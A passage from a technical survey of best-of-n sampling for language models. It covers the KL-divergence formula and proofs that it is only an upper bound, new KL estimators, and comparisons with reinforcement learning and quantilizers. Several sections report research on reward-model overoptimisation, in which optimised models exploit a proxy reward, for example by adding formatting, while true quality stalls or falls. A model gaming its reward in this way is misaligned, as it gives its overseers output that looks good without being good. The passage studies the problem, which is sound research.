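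Later accounts of best-of-n draw on *WebGPT* for a different formula, one that estimates how good the selected answers are. The obvious method is to run best-of-n many times and average the results, but at n = 64 each run uses up 64 answers. Nakano and colleagues instead draw N answers once, where N is at least n, and average over every possible subset of size n. After sorting the answers from worst to best by reward, they give the i-th one a weight equal to the share of subsets in which it would win:

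C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With four answers and n = 2 there are six pairs. The best answer wins three of them, the second-best two, the third one and the worst none. The weights rise in a straight line, just as the density 2u does, and for large N they approach n · u^(n−1) in general. The estimator for quality and the formula for KL therefore rest on the same curve.

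Nakano and colleagues judged the winners with a second reward model trained on separate data. Its predictions matched human preferences well up to n = 64, but the team expected them to become too high at large enough n.

*Measuring Goodhart's law* combined the estimator with the KL formula. Hilton, who also co-wrote *WebGPT*, and Gao used the first to estimate how well best-of-n does on the true objective and the second to calculate how much optimisation it has applied. Anyone with a batch of scored samples could now plot performance against KL for every n up to the batch size. Hilton and Gao illustrated the method with *WebGPT*'s largest model.

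### The condition on point masses

The same OpenAI post is also the first in this line of work to state a condition with the formula. It limits the exact answer to distributions with no point masses, also called atoms.

This condition is not quite enough, because scores can tie even when the base is atomless. In the earlier pass-or-fail example, 30% of a model's programs pass their tests. If best-of-10 keeps the first passing program it finds, it returns a passing program 97% of the time. With an atomless base, its KL is 1.051 nats, while the formula gives 1.403. Balasundaram and Rameshwar state a sufficient condition, which is that independent samples have distinct rewards with probability one. This also rules out atoms, since an atom can be drawn twice in the same batch and tie with itself.

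Language models do not meet either condition exactly, since their outputs are atoms, but the post still applies the formula to *WebGPT*. The justification must be that any particular long answer is too unlikely for this to matter. Beirami and colleagues describe this low-probability assumption as implicit in Hilton and Gao's derivation. That is fair for the approximation, since the post does not say how small the atoms' probabilities must be for a given n, but the post does state that the exact formula requires a distribution with no atoms.

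Some later work omitted the condition once the formula became a standard reference. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) calls it "the analytical formula", cites Hilton and Gao, and applies it to a best-of-64 sampler of language-model summaries without repeating the condition. Beirami and colleagues list six works that state the formula as an equality, including the 2020 summarisation paper, the OpenAI post and the 2022 study of reward-model overoptimisation by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They went on to prove that the formula is only an upper bound when there are atoms.

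The formula gives the KL divergence from the distribution that supplied the n samples, which depends on the sampling temperature. Stiennon and colleagues sampled their summaries at temperature 0.7, which favours the model's more likely words. Their 3.2 nats for best-of-64 is the divergence from the model at that temperature, and the divergence from the same model at temperature 1 would be different.

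The 2023 paper has a similar problem. It lists 3.17 nats for best-of-64 alongside KLs measured on sampled texts, such as 0.55 nats for a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries. The measured KLs are distances from the original GPT-3, but the 64 candidates seem, from their label, to come from FeedME, an already fine-tuned model. If so, 3.17 nats is an upper bound on the distance from FeedME, and the formula cannot give the distance from GPT-3.

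## 2022–2023: Best-of-n and reinforcement learning compared by KL

The formula allowed researchers to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, the main method of training a language model against a reward model. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights in many small steps to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Its KL has no simple formula, but researchers can estimate it by sampling texts from the trained model and averaging the log probability ratios. They could then plot output quality against KL for both methods on one graph. The first large measurements, published in 2022, showed that the two methods gave different results at the same KL.

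### Early comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues had seen a sign of this in 2020. Their summarisers trained by reinforcement learning had KLs of 1.8 to 19 nats, while the best-of-n summarisers they list had KLs of at most 5.2. In reinforcement learning, they controlled the KL only indirectly, through the penalty β. With one reward model, lowering β from 0.10 to 0.07 and then to 0.05 raised the KL from 3.8 to 9.4 and then to 19 nats. When the two methods reached the same average score, human raters judged their summaries to be of similar quality, but the model trained by reinforcement learning was farther from the base model.

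Reinforcement learning was also pushed much further to see when it would fail. Raters first liked the summaries more and then less, until higher reward model scores went with lower human preference. One of these models had a KL of 250 nats, which best-of-n would need about 10^109 samples to reach.

In *WebGPT*, best-of-n did better than reinforcement learning. People preferred best-of-64 answers to the base model's 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained by reinforcement learning. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons unrelated to KL. Best-of-64 uses more computation per question and can visit many more websites. Most of the reward model's training data also came from the base model and best-of-n, so its ratings may have been more reliable for the kinds of answers best-of-n selects. The comparison did not match the two methods by KL.

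In April 2022, Hilton and Gao reported in a post for OpenAI that reinforcement learning, in settings such as summarisation, typically reached a KL of around 10 nats before the true objective began to decline. Best-of-n needs around 60,000 samples to reach the same KL, but the quality may differ. They wrote that "not all nats are equal", because best-of-n achieves more per nat at small KLs but needs more computation at large ones. Ten nats is also only a rough guide, since the final summarisers from 2020, which raters preferred to human-written summaries, had KLs of 14 and 18 nats.

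### Why the graphs use the square root of KL

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) noticed that a chat model's score rose roughly linearly with √KL during training, so doubling the gain took about four times the KL.

Their explanation starts with a small change to the base model. The average score changes in proportion to the size of the change, because the base was not already optimised for the score. KL is at its minimum of zero when nothing changes, so it grows with the square of the change. Suppose heads scores 1 and tails scores 0. Raising a fair coin's chance of heads to 55% adds 0.05 to the average score and gives a KL of 0.005 nats. Raising it to 60% adds 0.10 and gives a KL of 0.020 nats.

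Bai and colleagues conjectured that the straight line might be an upper limit on the score reinforcement learning can reach at a given KL. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a related limit for an idealised model. If the true values of outputs are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy with a KL of at most K can raise the average true value by more than σ√(2K).

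Bai and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the 2020 summarisation results, which they describe as plotting the average score of the top k of N samples against log(N/k). That quantity is the quantilizer's KL formula, log(1/q), with q = k/N, and picking at random from the top k of N samples approximates a quantilizer when k is large. When k = 1, this procedure is best-of-n, and log N overstates its KL by up to one nat.

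### A gold model in place of human raters

Tracing a whole curve with human ratings is expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a fixed 6-billion-parameter reward model. They treated its rating, called the gold score, as the true value. In each pair of answers, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

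They then optimised a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and measured the gold score of the results. They also tried a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters. Best-of-n went up to n = 60,000, or a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty.

One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a muddled answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than "A sponge" (0.90 against 0.23) but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single questions are erratic, and the trend is clear only in averages over many questions.

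On average, the gold score rose with KL, reached a peak and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted a different curve for each method. In the table, d is √KL, and the gold score of the base model is set to zero. The numbers α and β are fitted separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
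| d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

The last three rows follow from the first. For instance, if best-of-n peaks at n = 25, its KL there is 2.26 nats, and the fitted curve returns to the base model's level at about 9 nats, which takes around 23,000 samples.

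The best-of-n curve has strong support within this experiment. Gao and colleagues chose its form using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and the curve then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They say the reinforcement learning curve probably does not hold near zero, where its slope is infinite.

Simple random error in the proxy cannot explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold gain is a fixed share of the proxy gain, or half of it if the noise varies as much as the gold score. More optimisation would therefore never lower the expected gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, for which its ratings are less closely related to the gold score.

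KL worked well as a scale for comparing results within a single method. The 6-billion-parameter model started from a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller one, but their scores peaked at almost the same KL. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every proxy size, while β was smaller for larger proxies, so their peaks came at larger KLs.

### Why reinforcement learning spends more KL

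Reinforcement learning needed more KL than best-of-n both to raise the gold score and to lower it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the difference in KL as a general feature of the two methods. Gao and colleagues attribute this difference to how each method moves away from the base model. Best-of-n selects from the base model's samples, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model produced by the previous step, and without a KL penalty the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

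Some of the KL from reinforcement learning can also come from changes that do not affect the score. Suppose training leads a model to begin every answer with "Certainly", a word that does not affect the score. If the base model did so one time in 20, this change adds log 20, or about 3 nats, to the KL. In general, the KL between two distributions of texts is the KL between their distributions of scores, plus the average KL between their distributions of texts with the same score. For best-of-n without ties, the second part is zero.

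The same is true of a quantilizer, so the gap between best-of-n and reinforcement learning is weak evidence about how best-of-n compares with a quantilizer. Gao and colleagues cite Taylor's quantilizer paper among the proposed remedies for overoptimisation but did not test a quantilizer. If no scores are tied, a quantilizer and best-of-n can perform differently at the same KL only because they favour different parts of the score range.

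A distribution with a small KL can also have a more inflated average score than one with a large KL. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example with three equally likely outputs, all with a true value of zero. The score is correct for two of them but is 1 for the third. One new distribution raises the third output's probability from 0.33 to 0.4 at a KL of 0.013 nats, and its average score is 0.4 too high. Another raises the probability of one of the correctly scored outputs to 0.7. Its KL is about 20 times as large, but its average score is only 0.15 too high.

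Gao and colleagues concluded that KL gives clean trends for any one method but "should not be used to compare the amount of optimization" between methods. Their results support this for the two methods they tested, which had different gold scores at the same KL. The size of the gap is less certain, because they used one reinforcement learning algorithm with mostly default settings. The best-of-n formula can only overstate the KL, so its errors do not explain the gap, and correcting them would make best-of-n look even more efficient.

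The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, in line with what Stiennon and colleagues had found with human raters. The match was still imperfect because reinforcement learning at first had a larger gap between its proxy and gold scores but later reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n.

Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given KL without measurably improving the gold score. The penalty's effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

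### Repeats with newer models

Researchers still plot best-of-n results against KL. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) used Google's Gemma models and varied n from 1 to 405, which corresponds to 0 to 5 nats under the formula. Its graphs compare reward models using only best-of-n, so they avoid the problem of comparing different methods by KL.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model design on a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, enough for best-of-n to reach a KL divergence of about 8 nats. Instead of reinforcement learning, they used exponential tilting, the ideal solution to the KL-penalised objective, and approximated it by reweighting the same answers.

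The study mainly measured how the peak gold score depends on the number of comparisons M used to train the proxy. For both methods, the peak grew roughly in line with √(log M). Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. The two methods therefore benefited similarly from extra data, but this does not retest the earlier result about KL, because the study compared each method at its own best setting and trained no model by reinforcement learning. Exponential tilting also changes probabilities only according to the score, so it avoids the extra KL that actual training can add.

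In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning. They used Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and took the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. They also ran best-of-n against the same proxies up to n = 256, where the KL is at most 4.5 nats.

Under reinforcement learning, the gold score levelled off while the proxy score kept rising. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to their use of a KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues left out of most runs. The evidence is thin. In one run with a weaker penalty, the gold score fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, but falls across the whole experiment reached 0.10.

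The two methods also exploited the proxy in different ways. When reinforcement learning trained a Qwen model against a Qwen proxy, formatting such as bulleted lists contributed nothing to the unmatched gain early in training but accounted for 35% of it by the end. Under best-of-n, formatting never contributed to that gain. Reinforcement learning can make a rare habit common by reinforcing it over hundreds of steps, whereas best-of-256 can make any given answer at most 256 times as likely as under the base model.

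## 2024–2025: The best-of-n formula proved to be an upper bound

In 2024, Beirami and colleagues showed that the KL divergence of best-of-n does not always equal log n − (n−1)/n. Their example was a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher than the other. Best-of-n then returns the higher-scoring output if it appears at least once in n samples.

All n tosses land tails with probability 1/2^n, so best-of-n returns heads with probability 1 − 1/2^n. Its KL from the fair coin is

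KL = log 2 − h(1/2^n),

where h(x) = −x · log x − (1−x) · log(1−x) is the entropy of a coin that lands one way with probability x. Entropy is never negative, so the KL cannot exceed log 2, or 0.693 nats, however large n is. The formula grows without limit.

| n | Chance of returning heads | True KL in nats | Formula in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 0.131 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 93.75% | 0.459 | 0.636 |
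| 10 | 99.9% | 0.685 | 1.403 |
| 64 | almost 100% | 0.693 | 3.175 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.693 | 5.909 |

Going from 10 tosses to 1,000 hardly changes what the rule returns, but the formula rises by 4.5 nats.

The example shows how badly the formula can fail when point masses are allowed. It does not contradict the 2022 OpenAI post, which excluded them. Beirami and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, proved that the formula can overstate the KL of best-of-n but never understate it.

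### Exact probabilities for a base with atoms

As in the background section, each output has a segment of the interval from 0 to 1, and the segment of output x runs from L to U. U is the total base probability of all outputs that score no higher than x, L is the total for those that score lower, and B(x) = U − L.

The winner scores no higher than x only if all n draws do, which happens with probability U^n. It scores lower than x with probability L^n. The difference is the probability that x wins:

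P(x) = U^n − L^n.

The three actions from the quantilizer section have base probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8, from best to worst. Best-of-4 returns the worst action with probability 0.8^4 = 0.410, the middle one with probability 0.95^4 − 0.8^4 = 0.405, and the best one with probability 0.185. The KL is 0.371 nats, while the formula gives 0.636.

Beirami and colleagues derived these probabilities for a finite set of outputs in which no two scores are equal. The calculation is easy for three actions but infeasible for a language model, because finding L and U for one answer requires scoring every other answer the model could have written.

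### Why the formula can only be too high

A short proof adds a hidden number to each draw. Choose the number uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of everything else, and rank the draws by score first and hidden number second. Two draws now tie only if their numbers agree exactly, which has probability zero. The pairs of output and hidden number therefore have an atomless distribution without ties, and the formula is exact for them:

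KL of the pairs = log n − (n−1)/n.

If we discard the number and keep only the output, we get ordinary best-of-n, because choosing at random among tied draws gives the same distribution as keeping the first of them. By the data-processing inequality, discarding part of an outcome cannot raise the KL between two distributions, so the KL of the outputs is at most log n − (n−1)/n.

The proof also gives the exact gap between the formula and the true KL. The KL of the pairs equals the KL of the outputs plus this gap, which is the KL divergence of the winner's hidden number from uniform given the output, averaged over the outputs that win.

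With two tosses of the coin, the formula gives 0.193 nats, of which 0.131 come from the output and 0.062 from the hidden number. If both tosses land heads, the one with the larger number wins, so the winner's number tends to be high. With 64 tosses, the winner is almost certainly heads, and its number is the largest of about 32. The formula then gives 3.175 nats, of which 2.482 come from the hidden number.

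When n is at least 2, every atom adds to the gap, because best-of-n tends to pick the higher hidden numbers within it. Tied scores also add to the gap, even if no single output is an atom. If best-of-n breaks ties by another feature of the text, such as its length, the proof still works with that feature as a second score.

Beirami and colleagues proved the bound without hidden numbers by replacing the curve n · u^(n−1) with its average over each output's segment. The KL lost on each segment equals that output's share of the gap between the formula and the true KL.

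### The same argument for the quantilizer

Likewise, log(1/q) overstates the KL of a quantilizer when the base distribution has atoms, because it includes the KL of the hidden number. A quantilizer that ranks pairs of output and number can always keep exactly the top fraction q, so its KL on pairs is log(1/q). The KL of the outputs alone is lower by the average KL of the hidden number given the output.

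Outputs entirely above the cutoff lose nothing, because the quantilizer accepts them whatever their number. It accepts only the highest numbers in the group at the cutoff, taking q − w of the group's total probability t. The number's KL there is log(t/(q − w)), and the quantilizer returns an output from this group with probability (q − w)/q. Their product is the term subtracted from log(1/q) in the quantilizer section.

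A quantilizer's KL therefore falls below its formula's value only when an atom straddles the cutoff. Best-of-n's density curve rises across every atom, so its formula is not exact for any n above 1.

### Extensions and earlier work

Later in 2024, Mroueh extended the bound to infinite sets of outputs and to scores that give several outputs the same value. Beirami and colleagues had assumed that every output has a different score, which is false for pass/fail scores. Mroueh's proof also uses the data processing inequality. It converts the exponential variables from the earlier derivation into scores and then into outputs, and neither conversion can increase the KL divergence.

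Converting from scores to outputs requires assuming that best-of-n keeps the base proportions among outputs with the same score. This assumption holds when best-of-n keeps the first of several tied draws but not when it keeps the shortest, and the hidden-number proof covers both cases.

Mroueh's argument also applies to other measures of distance, such as total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Total variation is at most 0.921 for best-of-64 and never exceeds 0.5 for the coin.

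Dytso and colleagues had proved a related bound in 2020. They used a divergence to measure how strongly the order statistics of a sample depend on each other, and showed that its value for uniform samples is an upper bound for samples from any distribution, including discrete ones. Their proof used the same data-processing argument, treating a discrete sample as a uniform one with some detail removed. But their theorem does not compare the largest value with an ordinary draw.

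The comparison with an ordinary draw had also been published, but only for continuous distributions. Besides the 2004 theorem of Ebrahimi, Soofi and Zahedi, Dytso and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Abbasnejad and Arghami, which covers a family of divergences related to KL. Applying the data-processing step to either result would have proved the best-of-n bound in one line. The method therefore predates 2024, but the bound itself seems to have first appeared in the work of Beirami and colleagues.

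Dytso and colleagues also warned that such bounds can be very loose. For uniform samples, the dependence between the largest and second-largest values approaches 0.577 nats as the sample grows. For coin tosses it approaches zero, because both values are almost certainly heads.

### When the gap is small

The formula is nearly exact if the n draws are unlikely to contain the same output twice. Beirami and colleagues proved that, when no two outputs have the same score,

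gap ≤ 2n(n−1) · Σ B(x)².

The sum is the collision probability of the base, the chance that two independent samples from it are identical. Since n draws contain n(n−1)/2 pairs, the bound is four times the expected number of identical pairs. If no output has a base probability above δ, the collision probability is at most δ, so the gap is at most 2n(n−1)δ.

This guarantee is very loose. For a base that is uniform over 10,000 outputs, it limits the gap at n = 64 to 0.81 nats, but the true gap is about two millionths of a nat. The guarantee is loose because it depends on whether any two draws coincide, while the gap depends mostly on how often the winning output is drawn. An output with base probability ε is drawn nε times on average.

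The next table gives the gap for a base with a large number of equally likely outputs.

| Average number of copies of each output, nε | Gap in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 3.61 |

Even when n equals the number of possible outputs, the formula is only 0.04 nats too high. The gap in the first row is about (nε)²/24, so making every output ten times less likely makes the gap a hundred times smaller. Balasundaram and Rameshwar found the same inverse-square rate in a related problem. They chose a score for which best-of-n and exponential tilting give the same distribution when the base distribution is continuous, and measured the KL divergence between the two when the base is uniform over finitely many outputs.

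### When it grows without limit

Let ε now be the base probability of the highest-scoring output. As n grows, best-of-n returns this output almost every time, and its KL approaches log(1/ε). The formula keeps rising with log n, so the gap between the two approaches log(nε) − 1. Beirami and colleagues proved a lower bound on the gap that also grows as log(nε).

The KL divergence is also at most log(1/ε) for every n. Best-of-n cannot raise the top output's probability above 1, so the ratio of its best-of-n probability to its base probability is at most 1/ε. For any other output, this ratio is at most n(1−ε)^(n−1). Multiplying that bound by ε gives the probability that the top output appears exactly once in n draws, which is at most 1, so the ratio is also at most 1/ε. The KL divergence is an average of the logs of these ratios, so it cannot exceed log(1/ε).

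If several outputs tie for the top score and best-of-n keeps the first it finds, ε is their total probability. Hilton and Gao's OpenAI post already contains the formula for this ceiling. They note that taking the first sample that lands in a given set gives a KL of minus the log of the set's base probability. With enough draws, best-of-n on a pass-or-fail score selects its output this way.

### A pass-or-fail score

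Suppose 20% of a model's programs pass their tests, and best-of-n returns the first program that passes, or any program if none does. With n = 16, all the programs fail with probability 0.8^16 = 0.028, so best-of-16 returns a passing program 97.2% of the time. Passing programs have a probability ratio of 0.972/0.2 = 4.86, and failing ones have a ratio of 0.028/0.8 = 0.035. The KL is

0.972 · log 4.86 + 0.028 · log 0.035 = 1.44 nats.

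The formula gives 1.84 nats, which is more than any number of draws could produce, since the ceiling is log 5, or 1.61 nats.

| n | Share of runs that return a passing program | True KL in nats | Formula in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.0% | 0.069 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 59.0% | 0.365 | 0.636 |
| 8 | 83.2% | 0.925 | 1.204 |
| 16 | 97.2% | 1.442 | 1.835 |
| 64 | almost 100% | 1.609 | 3.175 |

These figures hold however many different programs the model can write. Best-of-n returns passing programs in the same proportions as the base model, so only the change in the pass rate contributes to the KL. If a reward model chose the best of the passing programs, the KL would rise towards the formula's value, and the extra nats would reflect a preference among those programs.

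### An estimator that uses the winner's probability

The true KL of best-of-n on a language model is out of reach, but the model does give the probability of any answer it writes. Beirami and colleagues built an estimator from that number. Let ε be the base probability of the winning answer, and let s = 1 − (1−ε)^n, the chance that an answer with this probability appears at least once in n draws. The estimate is

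d(ε) = s · log(s/ε) + (1−s) · ( log n + (n−1) · log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n ).

The estimate is what the KL divergence would be if the winning answer were the best possible one and each other answer had negligible probability. The value of d(ε) is almost equal to the original formula when ε is tiny, and close to log(1/ε) when nε is large.

If ε belongs to the highest-scoring of all possible answers, d(ε) is a proven upper bound on the true KL. In practice nobody knows which answer that is, so the estimator uses the winning answer from each best-of-n run and averages d(ε) over many runs.

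If "pass" and "fail" are the only two outputs in the pass-or-fail example with n = 16, the true KL is 1.44 nats. The proven bound, using ε = 0.2, is 1.49. The estimator gives 1.49 when best-of-16 returns a pass and 0.22 when it returns a fail, for an average of 1.46.

Beirami and colleagues conjectured that the estimator's average is never below the true KL, and the conjecture held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases. No proof seems to have been published since, although one of the paper's lemmas leads to a short one.

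The gap is an average, over winning outputs, of the KL between the winner's hidden number and a uniform one. For an output whose segment runs from L to U, this KL depends only on the ratio L/U. It shrinks as the ratio approaches 1, because the curve n · u^(n−1) then varies less across the segment relative to its height. Moving the segment to the top of the interval, so that it runs from 1 − ε to 1, changes the ratio from 1 − ε/U to 1 − ε. Since U is at most 1, the ratio cannot fall and the KL cannot rise. The estimator multiplies this new KL by s, which is at most 1, and subtracts the result from the formula. It therefore never subtracts more than the winning output's original KL, so its average is at least the true KL.

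A single run can be far off, however. The estimate always lies between zero and the original formula, so at n = 64 its standard deviation is at most 1.59 nats. Averaging M runs divides the standard deviation by √M, so bringing it below 0.1 nats could take about 250 runs, or 16,000 samples, in the worst case. The paper gives a number of runs that grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision, which is too few to guarantee that precision.

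In *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) proposed a KL estimator for soft best-of-n. Soft best-of-n draws n samples and picks one with probability proportional to e^(score/β). The estimate is log n minus the entropy of these probabilities, so it needs only the scores. They proved that its average is at least the true KL of soft best-of-n, and less than log 2 above the KL of exponential tilting with the same β.

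As β approaches zero, soft best-of-n becomes ordinary best-of-n. In this limit, Phan and colleagues' estimate is log n if all scores differ, which is up to a nat higher than the usual formula. With ties, it can be more accurate than the formula, because k samples tied for the top score share the weight and the estimate becomes log(n/k). In the pass-or-fail example with n = 16, it averages 1.66 nats, compared with the true 1.44 and the formula's 1.84.

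### Tests on synthetic distributions and on Gemma

Beirami and colleagues first tested their estimator on uniform distributions over 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 outputs, which are small enough to compute the KL exactly. In each case the true KL followed the formula at first, then levelled off once n was close to the number of outputs. The estimator stayed near the true KL throughout.

They also designed harder cases. In one, the best of five outputs has a base probability of 0.0001 and the other four share the rest equally. When n is small, best-of-n is usually choosing among the four common outputs, and the true KL rises quickly to about log 4, or 1.39 nats. It stays near that level until n is large enough for the samples to include the rare output, and eventually reaches 9.21 nats. At n = 1,000 the true KL is 1.82 nats, while the formula gives 5.91.

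In another case, the three best of 200 outputs have probabilities of 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.1, so the KL rises in several steps. The estimator's average followed these steps closely, but individual estimates varied widely, depending on whether a rare output was drawn.

The team ran a test on a real model, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using four prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. The prompts asked the model to turn "It is going to rain tomorrow" into a yes-or-no question, describe what a computer motherboard does, name the capital of France and give three tips for staying healthy. Each response's score was the log probability that the model gave it.

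On the two prompts with the most predictable responses, including the question about France, the formula was a loose bound even at n of about 20. The estimator gave much lower values, very close to the proven bound. To compute that bound, the team used 100 samples to bound the probability of the top response. The results were similar when the score favoured shorter responses.

The test is good evidence that the formula can fail on a real model at small n, but weaker evidence that the estimator is accurate at small n. The proven bound and the estimator use the same function d, so they agree whenever the winning response is about as probable as the top-scoring one. Scoring responses by their own probability makes that likely, and it also makes the most common response the best one, which is the least favourable case for the formula. The team picked the four prompts by hand, so the test does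 not show how often the formula fails in ordinary use.

When responses are scored by length, they often tie because lengths are whole numbers. The estimator uses only the winning response's probability, rather than the total probability of all responses of that length. It is still an upper bound, but it misses the part of the gap caused by ties.

### Short answers, long answers and coarse scores

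The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so any particular long text is usually extremely unlikely. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59, and a 200-token answer has a probability of less than a billionth. In 64 draws, the short answer would appear about 38 times, and the long one would almost never repeat. The formula is therefore inaccurate for "What is the capital of France?" but very accurate for an essay, provided that few essays have the same score.

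A long text can still have a high probability if it is predictable. A model reciting a well-known licence might give each token a probability of 0.999, so a 200-token passage would have a probability of about 0.82. Sampling at a low temperature also concentrates probability on a few texts, which widens the gap between the formula and the actual KL divergence.

The formula's accuracy depends on how probable the winning answers are, and these may differ from the answers the model usually gives. If the model answers "Paris" 99% of the time but a rare, elaborate reply scores higher, the formula can be accurate until n is large enough for that reply to appear repeatedly among the samples.

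Coarse scores make the formula overestimate KL at any output length. Suppose a judge marks essays out of ten and gives full marks to one in ten, and no two essays are alike. If best-of-n keeps the first essay with full marks, its KL never exceeds log 10, or 2.30 nats, but the formula gives 3.17 at n = 64. The collision bound does not apply here because it requires every output to have a different score.

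Researchers usually report an average KL over many prompts, but the formula gives the same value for every prompt. Suppose one prompt in five has a near-certain answer that is also the highest-scoring, and the rest have long, varied answers. At n = 64, the average KL is then about 2.5 nats, while the formula gives 3.2.

Some systems apply best-of-n several times within one answer. Blockwise best-of-n draws n continuations of a fixed number of tokens, appends the best to the answer, and repeats. Beirami and colleagues proved that its KL is at most the formula's value times the expected number of blocks, much as KL adds up over repeated quantilization. With n = 4 and four blocks, the bound is 2.55 nats, about the same as for best-of-34 on the whole answer. Short blocks are more predictable than whole answers, so the blockwise bound is likely to be looser than the whole-answer one.

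### What the correction does to earlier plots

Beirami and colleagues describe earlier plots of score or win rate against KL as conservative for best-of-n. Researchers had measured the scores correctly but calculated the KL with the formula, which can overstate it. Some points therefore belonged further to the left, at the same score but a lower KL.

The correction is less favorable to best-of-n where the true value has begun to fall. It moves the points from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments to the left, so the gold score starts to fall at a smaller KL than their plot suggests. The formula is a safe upper limit on how far best-of-n has moved from the base, but it can overstate the KL at which further selection becomes harmful.

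For long answers, the correction is probably tiny at commonly used values of n. It could matter at n = 60,000, the largest value in the 2022 experiments. A 20-token answer whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.6 has a base probability of about 0.00004. It would almost never appear in 64 draws but would appear about twice in 60,000.

Comparing best-of-n with a quantilizer takes more care, because their formulas can overstate KL by different amounts. In the pass-or-fail example, the formulas give about 1.8 nats for both best-of-16 and a quantilizer with q = 0.16. If the quantilizer treats all passing programs alike, its true KL is 1.61 nats, compared with 1.44 for best-of-16. The quantilizer also passes every time, while best-of-16 fails in 2.8% of runs.

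## 2024–2026: Scores reached at equal KL

On an atomless base without ties, both KL formulas are exact, so the two rules can have exactly the same KL. Setting log(1/q) equal to log n − (n−1)/n gives the matching rule

q = e^((n−1)/n) / n,

which is close to 2.72/n for large n. Best-of-10, for example, pairs with q = 0.246. At equal KL, best-of-n has the higher win rate, which is the chance that a selected output outscores a fresh base sample, with ties counted as half. The quantilizer needs fewer samples, and for some scores it also reaches a higher average.

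### Win rates

An output at rank u outscores a fresh base sample with probability u, so a rule's win rate is the average rank of its outputs. A quantilizer samples uniformly from the ranks between 1 − q and 1, so its win rate is 1 − q/2. With best-of-n, the n candidates and the fresh sample are n + 1 draws from the base, each equally likely to be the best. Best-of-n therefore wins with probability n/(n+1).

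Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, worked out the highest win rate that any rule can reach at a given KL. Maximising the average rank with a KL penalty is the usual penalised objective with rank in place of the score, so the best rule is exponential tilting on rank. Its density is proportional to e^(cu), where a larger c means stronger selection, and it has

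win rate = 1/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1/c,

KL = c · (win rate) − log((e^c − 1)/c).

| KL in nats | n | Matching q | Quantilizer's win rate | Best-of-n's win rate | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.193 | 2 | 0.824 | 58.8% | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 1.403 | 10 | 0.246 | 87.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% |
| 3.615 | 100 | 0.027 | 98.65% | 99.01% | 99.01% |

Best-of-n's win rate is always within one percentage point of the optimum, and Gui and colleagues found the widest gap at n = 2. The quantilizer trails by eight points at n = 2 and by less than half a point at n = 100. The shrinking gap is a little misleading, because every rule's win rate approaches 100%. The quantilizer's loss rate, relative to that of best-of-n, increases with n. At n = 10 it loses to a fresh sample 12.3% of the time, compared with 9.1% for best-of-n, and for large n it loses about 1.36 times as often as best-of-n.

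At the same win rate, a quantilizer has a modestly higher KL divergence than best-of-n. The win rates are equal when q = 2/(n+1). For n = 10, the KL divergence is then 1.705 nats for the quantilizer and 1.403 nats for best-of-n. The gap approaches 0.31 nats for large n.

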